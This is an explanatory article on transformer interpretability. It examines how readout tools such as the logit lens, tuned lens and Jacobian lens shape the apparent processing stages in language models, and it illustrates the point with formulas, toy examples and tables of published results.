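# How Probes, Lenses and Other Measuring Tools Shape the Processing Stages Seen in Transformers

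## What does it mean to say that a transformer works in stages?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers inside all the layers together to improve that prediction, without assigning a job to any single layer.

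Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, report that a transformer's layers divide the work by depth. In the usual account, early layers combine word pieces into words, middle layers compute what the words mean in context, and late layers turn the result into a prediction. A stage is a run of adjacent layers that do one kind of work, and a boundary is the depth at which one stage gives way to the next.

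Researchers infer stages from indirect measurements. They apply a readout, meaning any procedure that turns a layer's activations (the numbers it produces on a given text) into a single number or a prediction, and plot the results from the first layer to the last. They then interpret the bends, humps and plateaus in these curves as stages. Some of the bends come from the model and some from the readout procedure, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens to a token as it passes through the model.

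### From a token to a prediction

The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still dissect a great deal). From then on it keeps one vector per token, and each layer adds its output to that vector:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector that enters layer l, and F_l is everything the layer computes. Each layer updates this vector, which is called the residual stream. F_l has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head gives a weight to the current token and every token before it, with the weights summing to one, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in those proportions. Strictly, F_l therefore also depends on the residual streams of the earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network whose units researchers call neurons, works on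 each token's vector alone. GPT-2 runs attention and then the MLP, while Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, runs the two in parallel.

Written out over all L layers, the last vector is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

So a layer can only add to the vector it receives, and to remove something it has to add the opposite. This is why an experimenter can skip a layer and still get an output, since the next layer receives a vector of the right shape either way. It is also a reason to expect gradual change, because wherever F_l is small relative to h_l, the vector that leaves a layer is close to the one that entered.

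Before each part of a layer, and once more at the very end, the model applies layer normalisation:

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x) + b

where γ and b are trained parameters. The division strips out the overall size of x: double every entry of the residual stream and the result is the same. An addition of a given size therefore counts for less once the stream has grown large, and growth alone can make late layers look different from early ones.

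After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the normalised vector into one score per token. These scores are the logits, z = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L). The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Two measures of such probabilities come up often. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures the spread of a distribution in bits. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely, which for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 15.6 bits. KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / q_i), measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is zero if the two are equal and large if q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, an early prediction of 25 per cent each has an entropy of 2 bits,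 and a final prediction of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent has an entropy of 1.36 bits. With the final prediction as p and the early one as q, the KL divergence is 0.64 bits.

A transformer makes its prediction only at the end, but the logit lens produces an intermediate prediction at every layer. The blogger nostalgebraist described this method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, which gives a full distribution over the vocabulary. In the original post, these distributions "gradually converge" on the final one, often getting close to it long before the last layer. However, the unembedding matrix was trained for the last layer, so it may not decode earlier layers accurately.

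### The four-stage hypothesis

The best-known claim that transformers work in stages comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They propose stages as a way to partly reconcile two views. On the iterative-inference view, each layer moves the residual stream a little closer to the answer, and neighbouring layers do overlapping work. On the circuit view, particular heads and neurons have distinct, specialised roles. In their account, layers within a stage do overlapping work, while different stages do different kinds of work.

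The June 2025 revision of the paper covers sixteen models from five families: four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia, three of Microsoft's Phi, two of Meta's Llama 3.2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers, so they are small by present standards. The experiments used one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large public collection of documents, unless they needed special text.

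In their central experiments, Lad and colleagues deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones. To delete a layer, they set its output to zero, so that h_(l+1) = h_l and the next layer received the vector unchanged. This is a form of ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what changes. To swap layers, they ran layer l+1 before layer l. They did this at every layer of the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then compared the altered model with the intact one by the KL divergence between their outputs and by how often their top predictions matched.

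The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions after layers were deleted or swapped, with no retraining. That range must describe the interior of the network, because interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model, leaving a flat, high-entropy output. Swapping the last two layers was about as damaging in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Between these ends, deleting layers did little harm and swapping them did even less, which Lad and colleagues take as a hint that some of the operations commute. *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which also studied frozen pretrained models, found that the middle layers were surprisingly uniform and that, on some classes of problems, the models tolerated having layers skipped, reordered or run in parallel.

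Deletion supports only part of the four-stage scheme. It separates the two ends of the network from a broad middle, but it does not show the boundary between stages two and three, which lies inside that middle. The collapse after deleting the first layer is also hard to interpret. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding (the initial lookup), and that without it the later layers get a kind of input they never received in training. The size of the collapse could then reflect how unfamiliar that input is, and may not be good evidence of what kind of work the first layer does.

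For the stages themselves they bring in other readouts.

The first stage is detokenization, in which the model combines nearby tokens into words and entities. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". Lad and colleagues made it the name of a stage. They measured how much attention each layer puts on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that early layers attend far more to nearby tokens and that this preference fades with depth. They also looked for individual heads that join up words, feeding the models 16-token sequences whose last four tokens made up a single word. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one, and the last piece attended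 most strongly to the first. Random sequences did not produce this pattern.

The next stage is feature engineering, where the model builds up features such as which sense of a word is meant. The evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. This probe was trained on the Word-in-Context task, which is to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy climbed through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. But the plotted accuracies range only from roughly 52 to 63 per cent, and guessing would get about half of the answers right.

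The other half of the argument for this stage is that the features are present but the prediction has not yet formed. Lad and colleagues write that the logit lens shows high entropy and "low" KL divergence from the final output through the early and middle layers. "Low" should be "high", since a low KL would mean that the prediction was nearly finished. In their plots, the vertical axes for KL run up to 8 for GPT-2 and Phi and up to 10 for Pythia, and the caption describes KL falling as the share of prediction-related neurons rises. The next part of the paper also describes KL declining steadily from around the middle layers. KL must be zero at the last layer, where the logit lens is the model's output, so a steady decline to that point means it was not low in the middle. The slip may come from the paper's other use of KL, to compare the intact model with one that has a layer deleted, because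 that KL is low in the middle layers.

Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint of the model. Entropy and KL under the logit lens begin to fall, and what Lad and colleagues call prediction neurons appear. Every MLP neuron adds a fixed vector w_out to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so W_U · w_out gives its direct effect on every logit. Prediction and suppression neurons both have an effect near zero for most tokens, but for a few tokens the effect is strongly positive in prediction neurons and strongly negative in suppression neurons. Both distributions of effects have high kurtosis, with skews of opposite sign. To test whether such neurons work as a group, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell from 24 tokens of context whether the final token ends in "-ing". Probes on several neurons together outperformed probes on any one of them.

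In all sixteen models, residual sharpening occupies the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLP outputs are largest. The name doesn't fit every model. An earlier version of the paper noted that entropy rises at the end in some Pythia models, so the distribution flattens instead of sharpening. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), renames this fourth stage "residual calibration" and presents the stages as a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract presented them as a framework.

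| Stage | Rough place | Signature | Tool behind the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Output collapses after a deletion or swap | Ablation, layer swaps |
| | | Attention stays close to the current token | Attention weight by distance |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Word-sense accuracy peaks | Probe |
| | | Predictions stay vague | Logit lens (entropy, KL) |
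| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Entropy and KL fall | Logit lens |
| | | Prediction neurons multiply | Neuron counts |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Suppression neurons take over | Neuron counts |
| | | MLP outputs grow | Norm (length) of MLP output |
| The scheme as a whole | All layers | Blocks of similar layers | CKA |

The last row refers to centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two layers' activations are on the same inputs. Maps of these scores for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B show blocks of similar layers, but neighbouring layers would be somewhat similar in any case because each layer's output includes its input.

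The nine pieces of evidence in the table are not all independent. Entropy, KL and both neuron counts are all computed using the unembedding matrix, W_U. If W_U is a poor guide to what a middle layer writes, then the vagueness of the second stage, the falling curves of the third, and the neurons of the third and fourth are all in doubt. The agreement between these measures is therefore weaker support for the stages than it seems.

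### Sharp and gradual boundaries

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between their stages are approximate, and that single tokens may follow other paths through the network. An earlier version of their paper also warned that averaging over many tokens can hide what happens to particular classes of token. Later papers tend to leave out these caveats. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject by stating that layers have distinct behaviours that "change sharply in depth", and credits Lad and colleagues with the term "stages of inference".

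Lad and colleagues' descriptions vary too. The earlier version of their paper called the fall in KL a "phase transition", while the 2025 text calls the same kind of curve a "steady decline". An appendix reports that the similarity between a swapped layer's output and the output of the layer it replaced changes sharply about halfway through Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues interpret this change as the boundary between stages two and three. The curves were smoother for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, than for Pythia, which has 24.

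A boundary between stages is sharp if the change from one kind of work to the next takes one layer or a few, and gradual if the change spreads over a large part of the depth. Both definitions depend on the number of layers, which is hard to read from most published curves because they plot models of different sizes on one axis of relative depth from 0 to 1. A change that takes up a tenth of that axis is about one layer in GPT-2 small and about five in GPT-2 XL. This matters more if stages stretch as models grow. According to the summary in *ShishuLM* (2025), a paper on slimming transformers down, Csordás and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that layers at similar relative depths match best, as though a larger model did the same things in finer steps. In small models, the distinction between sharp and gradual nearly disappears, because four stages in a twelve-layer model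 get three layers each and a change lasting "a few layers" would take up an entire stage.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how many layers detokenization takes. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which components carry an effect. In Llama2-7B, they traced the joining of English word pieces to a two-step process within layer 1. Across twelve models, the number of layers depended on how the model represents word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside attention, took 1 to 5 layers, while models that add a learned vector for each position took 5 to 10. GPT-2 uses learned vectors, so a process of that length would fill at least two fifths of its twelve-layer version. Detokenization therefore seems to end sharply in Llama2-7B, but it can be gradual in other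 architectures.

Readouts differ widely on where prediction begins, even within one model. Lad and colleagues, whose plots include Microsoft's 32-layer phi-2, found that entropy and KL divergence decline from around the middle layers. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) used the same projection through the unembedding to measure phi-2's accuracy on four-option humanities exam questions. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25 per cent until layer 22, then rose and levelled off by layer 26. Calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose over layers 25 to 28 and fell again by layer 31. By these measures, phi-2 has a sharp boundary two thirds of the way up and then a final phase that adjusts confidence, which fits the new name for the fourth stage, whereas entropy shows a long decline that begins much earlier. The two studies used different text, which may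 explain part of the difference, but exam accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so it cannot show a gradual build-up in the underlying scores.

Even the number of stages depends on the measure. In 2026, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed three stages (mixing, compression and refinement), which Blayney and colleagues adopt. The mixing stage is based on the entropy of attention weights, which Blayney and colleagues rescale so that 0 means all the weight is on one token and 1 means it is spread evenly over all tokens so far. In this scheme early layers mix broadly, whereas Lad and colleagues describe early attention as local. Both can be right, because a head that spreads its weight evenly over the last 16 of 256 tokens is local but still scores 0.5 for mixing, while a head that puts all its weight on one distant token scores 0. Whether the compression stage appears can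 also depend on the measure. In the looped models that Blayney and colleagues studied, which run the same layers several times, the residual stream did not consistently compress, yet probes trained on it for a downstream task still showed the performance pattern associated with that stage.

A tool can be wrong about a boundary between stages in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is to show a boundary where the model has none. Suppose the right token's logit starts at 0 and rises by 1 in every layer, while the logits of 50,000 other tokens stay at 0. The right token's probability is then e^z / (e^z + 50,000), where z is its logit. This is 6 per cent after eight layers, 31 after ten, 77 after twelve and 96 after fourteen. Someone who plots probability against depth will see it stay low until about layer 8 and approach 100 per cent by layer 14, and may well describe this as a transition,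 although the softmax produces the step from a logit that rises at a constant rate.

The other error is to blur a boundary that is really there. Suppose each token's prediction switches from wrong to right in a single layer, but that layer varies from token to token, spread evenly from layer 8 to layer 16. Average accuracy would then rise in a straight line across those nine layers, even though every token has a sharp boundary. An average over a million tokens of the Pile would show this gradual rise very clearly.

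## Does the logit lens make predictions look as if they form late?

The logit lens often makes predictions look as if they form late, by an amount that depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, it reaches half of the model's final accuracy a little over one layer later than a corrected lens does. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave nothing readable before layer 21 on a passage that the corrected lens could decode earlier. The delay comes from what the logit lens leaves out when it decodes a middle layer.

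### A prediction with the remaining layers missing

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the model's final scores follow from the state at any layer l plus everything that later layers add:

z = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

The logit lens keeps h_l and sets all the later updates to zero:

z_l = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by deleting every layer from l onwards. This is a far bigger intervention than the single-layer deletions that Lad and colleagues found mostly harmless. Belrose and colleagues also deleted single layers in Pythia 6.9B and found that only the first was crucial. But after a single deletion the remaining layers still process the hidden state, whereas the logit lens sends it straight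 to the unembedding.

This shortcut works surprisingly well for GPT-2. The examples in *interpreting GPT* come from running the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per vector, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens at first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". In most cases, the model's final choice already ranked high by the middle layers, even when another token ranked first. The input token dropped out after the first layer.

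One example in the post didn't fit this pattern. The first sentence of the prompt was about what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", and the second broke off after repeating the words "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed this prediction only in the very last layers. That is odd, because copying a repeated phrase should be easy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes a similar pattern on some induction tasks, where the model has to continue a repeated sequence. The lens shows a flat distribution through the early and middle layers and a specific prediction only in the last few.

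In such cases, GPT-2 may really retrieve the word late, or it may hold the word earlier in a form that W_U does not decode. The logit lens output looks the same either way. As the original post explains, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily in every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, but the lens would then return nonsense. The post argues that GPT-2 has little reason to do this, since a residual layer can easily leave its input unchanged and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. That makes a shared format across layers likely but not guaranteed, so how far the format drifts should be measured in each model.

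### Sources of the delay

Part of what a layer adds may be the same on every text. Training fits the unembedding to final vectors that include all of these constant parts, but the logit lens leaves out those from the remaining layers. Suppose that the only effect of each late layer on the scores of tokens A and B is to add 0.5 to A's score on every text, and that A finally beats B by 2 on one text. With n of these layers to go, the lens shows A ahead by 2 − 0.5n, so A takes the lead only when three layers remain. The prediction then looks as if it formed near the end, although the last layers add the same amount to A's score on every text.

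The format of the vectors also changes with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representation drift. To measure it in Pythia 12B, they compared the covariance matrices of every pair of layers. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each entry of the vector varies across tokens and which entries vary together. After they removed two outlier dimensions that dominated the comparison, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. They also found that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers before it. This is a problem for the logit lens because W_U is trained to read vectors in the final layer's format.

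The lengths of the rows of W_U matter as well. With w_t for the row of token t and x for the normalised state, the token's score is

w_t · x = |w_t| · |x| · cos(angle between w_t and x)

so at the same acute angle a token with a longer row gets a higher score. At the last layer, training has balanced lengths against angles. A middle-layer state may have no particular relation to the rows, and then each score is roughly a random number with a spread proportional to |w_t|. Long rows produce the most extreme scores and take first place by accident. If a tenth of a 50,000-token vocabulary had rows 30 per cent longer than the rest, and the scores were independent random numbers, that tenth would supply the top guess more than four times out of five. The right token has to overcome this noise before it shows up, which delays it.

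The tokens with long rows vary by model. In GPT-2, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports longer rows for tokens that the model is unlikely to generate. This may be why the early layers in nostalgebraist's plots sometimes gave oddities like "Garland". In the open model OLMo-1B, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that early in training, after 20 billion tokens, row length rises with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls for the most frequent tokens. Factors other than row length also favour some tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that frequent tokens tend to have larger unembedding values on the few dimensions where activations are extreme, so a state with large values there will raise the scores of common words.

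Common words do crowd out content in Microsoft's phi-2. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) ran the model on "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" and applied the logit lens at the last token. In the middle layers, both prompts gave the same filler words, such as "not", "made" and "more". Tuomi then subtracted one prompt's state from the other's before applying W_U, which cancels whatever the two states share, including any constant offset. The difference gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8. Through layer 24, at most one of the difference's top five tokens appeared in either prompt's own top twenty.

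Phi-2 therefore separates the food from the animal long before the logit lens gives much sign of it. The subtraction shows only that the two states differ in a direction that W_U maps to food words, so phi-2 may not be predicting a food word at layer 8. Tuomi also chose the published cases from several hundred readings and treats the particular words as illustrative. In five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the same distinction produced almost entirely different tokens. Still, *Calibration Across Layers* used the same kind of projection when it found that phi-2's exam answers stayed near chance until layer 22, and some of that late start may come from the readout.

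### A two-token example

A model with two tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how drift alone can make a smooth process look abrupt. The unembedding directions are u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 1), and there is no layer normalisation. At every layer l from 0 to 10, the state holds the right answer, but in a rotated position. If the answer is A, the state is u_A turned anticlockwise by θ = 90 − 9l degrees, and if the answer is B, it is u_B turned by the same angle. The state lines up with the correct unembedding direction at layer 10.

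The state is (cos θ, sin θ) when the answer is A and (−sin θ, cos θ) when it is B. The lens uses the first coordinate as the score for A and the second as the score for B, and predicts the answer with the higher score.

| Layer | Angle θ | Scores (A, B) when A is right | Scores (A, B) when B is right | Logit lens accuracy | Accuracy after rotating back by θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.00, 1.00 | −1.00, 0.00 | 50% | 100% |
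| 2 | 72° | 0.31, 0.95 | −0.95, 0.31 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 54° | 0.59, 0.81 | −0.81, 0.59 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | tie when A is right | 100% |
| 6 | 36° | 0.81, 0.59 | −0.59, 0.81 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 18° | 0.95, 0.31 | −0.31, 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0° | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

When B is the correct token, the lens predicts B at every layer. When A is correct, the lens predicts B through layer 4, ties at layer 5 and predicts A from layer 6. If each token is correct for half the inputs, accuracy stays at 50 per cent through layer 4 and reaches 100 per cent at layer 6. The angle changes by the same 9 degrees at every layer, and a readout that first rotates the state back is right from layer 0, but a researcher who saw only the accuracy curve would report a sharp boundary in the middle of the model.

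The jump is abrupt because accuracy counts only which score is larger, and it is late because the lens reads the layers in the wrong basis. On the inputs where A is right, the margin of A over B would climb steadily from −1 at layer 0 to +1 at layer 10. It would still cross zero at layer 5, so removing the delay takes a readout in the right basis, not just a smoother measure.

The model in the example has no default guess, but the lens can also make it look as if it does. Up to layer 4 the lens gives B on every input, so the model seems to start with B and later refine it to A where the context requires.

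### How biased the logit lens is in real models

Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of spurious default. At each layer, they averaged the probability the logit lens gave each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, and they did the same for the model's final output. They defined the lens's bias as the KL divergence between the two averages. If the lens were unbiased, the averages would match, even if it were often wrong about particular tokens.

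For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the tokens the model ends up predicting typically get a sixteenth of the share they should have. For comparison, the final output of Pythia 160M had a bias of 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger. The logit lens bias at a middle layer of GPT-Neo is several hundred times greater than that.

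The logit lens's predictions move predictably across layers, away from the tokens that it overrates. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational forecaster's beliefs should not move in a direction that is predictable in advance, because anyone who knew the direction could bet against the forecaster and profit. So at least some of the movement in a logit-lens curve is unrelated to new evidence from the text, which makes it misleading to treat the whole curve as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in.

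The logit lens fails differently in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, its top prediction is often just the input token. A second "dog" straight after "dog" is almost never a plausible continuation. Some models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so a state that still resembles its starting point will give the input token a high score. But GPT-2 shares its matrix this way, and its input tokens drop out of the top predictions after the first layer, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

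### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the logit lens one fault at a time. To make up for the constant part of the missing layers, Belrose and colleagues add a learned vector b_l to the state:

LogitLens(h_l + b_l)

To undo the drift, they also multiply the state by a learned square matrix A_l, which can rotate, stretch and mix its entries:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

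Each layer has its own pair (A_l, b_l), called a translator. In the two-token example, the ideal translator has b_l = 0 and an A_l that rotates the state clockwise by 90 − 9l degrees.

Training minimises the KL divergence D(p‖q_l) of the lens's prediction q_l from the model's final prediction p, averaged over text. Because the target is the model's output rather than the actual next word, knowledge that the model lacks doesn't help a translator reduce the loss. All the model's weights stay frozen, including W_U. Reusing W_U keeps the translator fairly small. For GPT-2 small, A_l has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million. When Belrose and colleagues tried training new unembeddings, they needed considerably more steps and often got worse results.

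Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens and then changes to lower the loss. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and all of a model's translators can be trained in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The main test was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise at the next token. A perplexity of 32 means the lens is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, and its curves varied less between separately trained models. It also had far less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo 2.7B. The logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of that model, even though Belrose and colleagues used a version from nostalgebraist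 that improves it by keeping the model's last layer in place.

The shape of the curve matters more for the question of stages. Under the tuned lens, perplexity tends to fall smoothly with depth. The translators also change gradually from layer to layer. A translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with only a small loss, and the loss is larger where the layers' covariance matrices differ more (rank correlation −0.78). Both results fit a format that drifts gradually, as in the two-token example.

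A learned map might find patterns that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the state that most affect the tuned lens's output, then replaced the state's value along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none mattered only to the lens. So the tuned lens picks up something that the model later uses.

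The choice of lens also changes which inputs look easy. A token's settling layer is the first layer from which a lens's top prediction stays equal to the final one. Belrose and colleagues compared settling layers in Pythia 12B with how early in training the model had settled on its answer, expecting examples learned late to need more layers too. The tuned lens's settling layers correlated better with training time on 8 of 11 tasks. On two of those eight, both involving pairs of questions or sentences, the logit lens gave negative correlations of −0.10 and −0.34, while the tuned lens gave 0.41 and 0.59. The logit lens did better on the remaining three tasks.

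The tuned lens may also shape the early guesses it shows. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used tuned lenses on Pythia 6.9B and found that the top guess after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the final layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret these common tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has absorbed the context. That is plausible, but a lens trained to match the model's output would also predict common tokens wherever the hidden state held little information about that output.

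### Rerunning the curves with a better lens

Published comparisons differ widely on how much the choice of lens matters. The largest shift is in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), where Oskin trained a 12-layer model from components built for interpretability and traced how it completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Under the logit lens, the relevant words appear only in layers 9 to 11. Under the tuned lens, they appear from layer 3, and the MLP in layer 5 writes "opposite", as if the model were computing an antonym. Across the middle layers in general, a learned lens raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

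The six-layer figure needs some caution because it comes from one prompt in an unusual model. The logit-lens results are for the final token, while the tuned-lens results are for whichever token position looked most relevant to the task, so part of the shift may come from the choice of position. In the tuned-lens lists, "worst" is the last of five words at layer 3, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and then disappears until layer 9. The gain in decoding accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a single prompt.

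Other comparisons show a smaller shift or none. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe trained to pick the right answer to analogy questions typically rises earlier than the logit lens, though the probe has the advantage of training on the answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can help to explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and saw no significant change in its results. That check used one random seed and only some of the layers. It also compared a positive label with a negative one, so a bias that inflates both equally would cancel out.

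In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to every layer of GPT-2 small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how often each lens's top guess was the actual next token. The gains in the table below are the differences between successive rows.

| After layer | Logit lens | Gain | Tuned lens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | – | 3.5% | – |
| 0 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
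| 1 | 3.9% | 0.9 | 9.7% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.0 | 10.7% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.1 | 11.7% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.9 | 12.6% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 2.7 | 16.2% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 2.2 | 19.0% | 2.8 |
| 7 | 17.0% | 6.2 | 24.6% | 5.6 |
| 8 | 22.7% | 5.7 | 29.7% | 5.1 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 6.8 | 34.9% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 4.9 | 37.3% | 2.4 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 4.6 | 39.0% | 1.7 |

At layer 5, the tuned lens is right almost twice as often as the logit lens (16.2 per cent against 8.6 per cent). At layer 11 the two are equal, because no layers remain for the logit lens to skip. The tuned lens reaches half of the final accuracy (19.5 per cent) just after layer 6, while the logit lens reaches it between layers 7 and 8.

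GPT-2 small's predictions improve faster in layers 7 to 9 than in the early layers under both lenses. With the tuned lens, Balogh reports a gain of 1.5 points per layer in the early phase and 5.3 in layers 7 to 9. With the logit lens, the gain averages 1.1 points per layer over layers 1 to 5 and 6.2 over layers 7 to 9. So the logit lens exaggerates the contrast, but the model's predictions do start to improve faster from about layer 5, and much faster from layer 7.

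Balogh describes a third, terminal phase and finds the same three phases with both lenses. The table supports the match between lenses less well. Under the tuned lens, the gains fall to 2.4 and 1.7 points in the last two layers, so the fast climb clearly ends at layer 9. Under the logit lens, the last two layers still gain 4.9 and 4.6 points, nearly as much as the layers before them. Much of that late gain makes up for the logit lens's lower accuracy at earlier layers. A researcher who used only the logit lens would attribute to layers 10 and 11 about 5 points of accuracy that the tuned lens already finds at layer 9.

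## When two lenses disagree, which one shows where a prediction forms?

When the tuned lens finds an answer before the logit lens, as in GPT-2 small, both results can be accurate because the lenses measure different things. The logit lens finds an answer once the state represents it in a form the unembedding can decode, so the prediction has usually formed by then. The tuned lens finds an answer as soon as a learned map can predict it from the state, which may be before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens, a newer method, measures which words a state makes the model more likely to output. It avoids some errors of the other two, but the words it finds may be predictions for a much later point in the text.

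### What stands in for the remaining layers

Every lens needs a substitute for the layers after layer l.

| Lens | Scores at layer l | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U · LayerNorm(h_l) | No map |
| Tuned lens | W_U · LayerNorm(A_l · h_l + b_l) | Training to match the model's final predictions |
| Jacobian lens | W_U · LayerNorm(J_l · h_l) | Average derivatives of the final state |

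Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of the final state per unit of change in entry j of h_l, for small changes. Gurnee and colleagues computed this table for the effect of each token position t on the final state at t and at every later position t′. They then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text:

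J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t) over prompts and all t′ ≥ t

On a single prompt, the derivatives mix a vector's general effect with its effect in that particular text. Averaging over prompts keeps the general effect but can hide effects that vary with context. If later layers use a feature to promote a word in half of all contexts and to suppress it equally strongly in the other half, the two effects cancel, and the Jacobian lens shows nothing even though the model uses the feature every time.

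The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix, as if the remaining layers passed every change through untouched. The Jacobian lens corrects the resulting error where the format of the vectors drifts across layers. In the two-token model, the state turns by 9 degrees per layer. If each layer turns whatever vector it receives, the derivative of the final state is a rotation by exactly the remaining angle, so the Jacobian lens gives the right answer from layer 0.

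The derivative-based lens does not correct for additions that are the same on every text, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The logit lens does not correct for them either, and only the tuned lens does, through its vector b_l.

### How a learned map can get ahead of the model

Training a lens to match the final prediction rewards it for using any feature that correlates with that prediction, whether or not the model uses the feature. Suppose a model must choose between two answers. In layer 6, an attention head fetches the deciding fact from an earlier token and puts the chosen answer ahead by 2 logits, which gives it a probability of 88 per cent. At layer 3, the last token's state lacks this fact and contains only a feature for the type of document, which no later layer uses but which predicts the model's answer on 90 per cent of texts.

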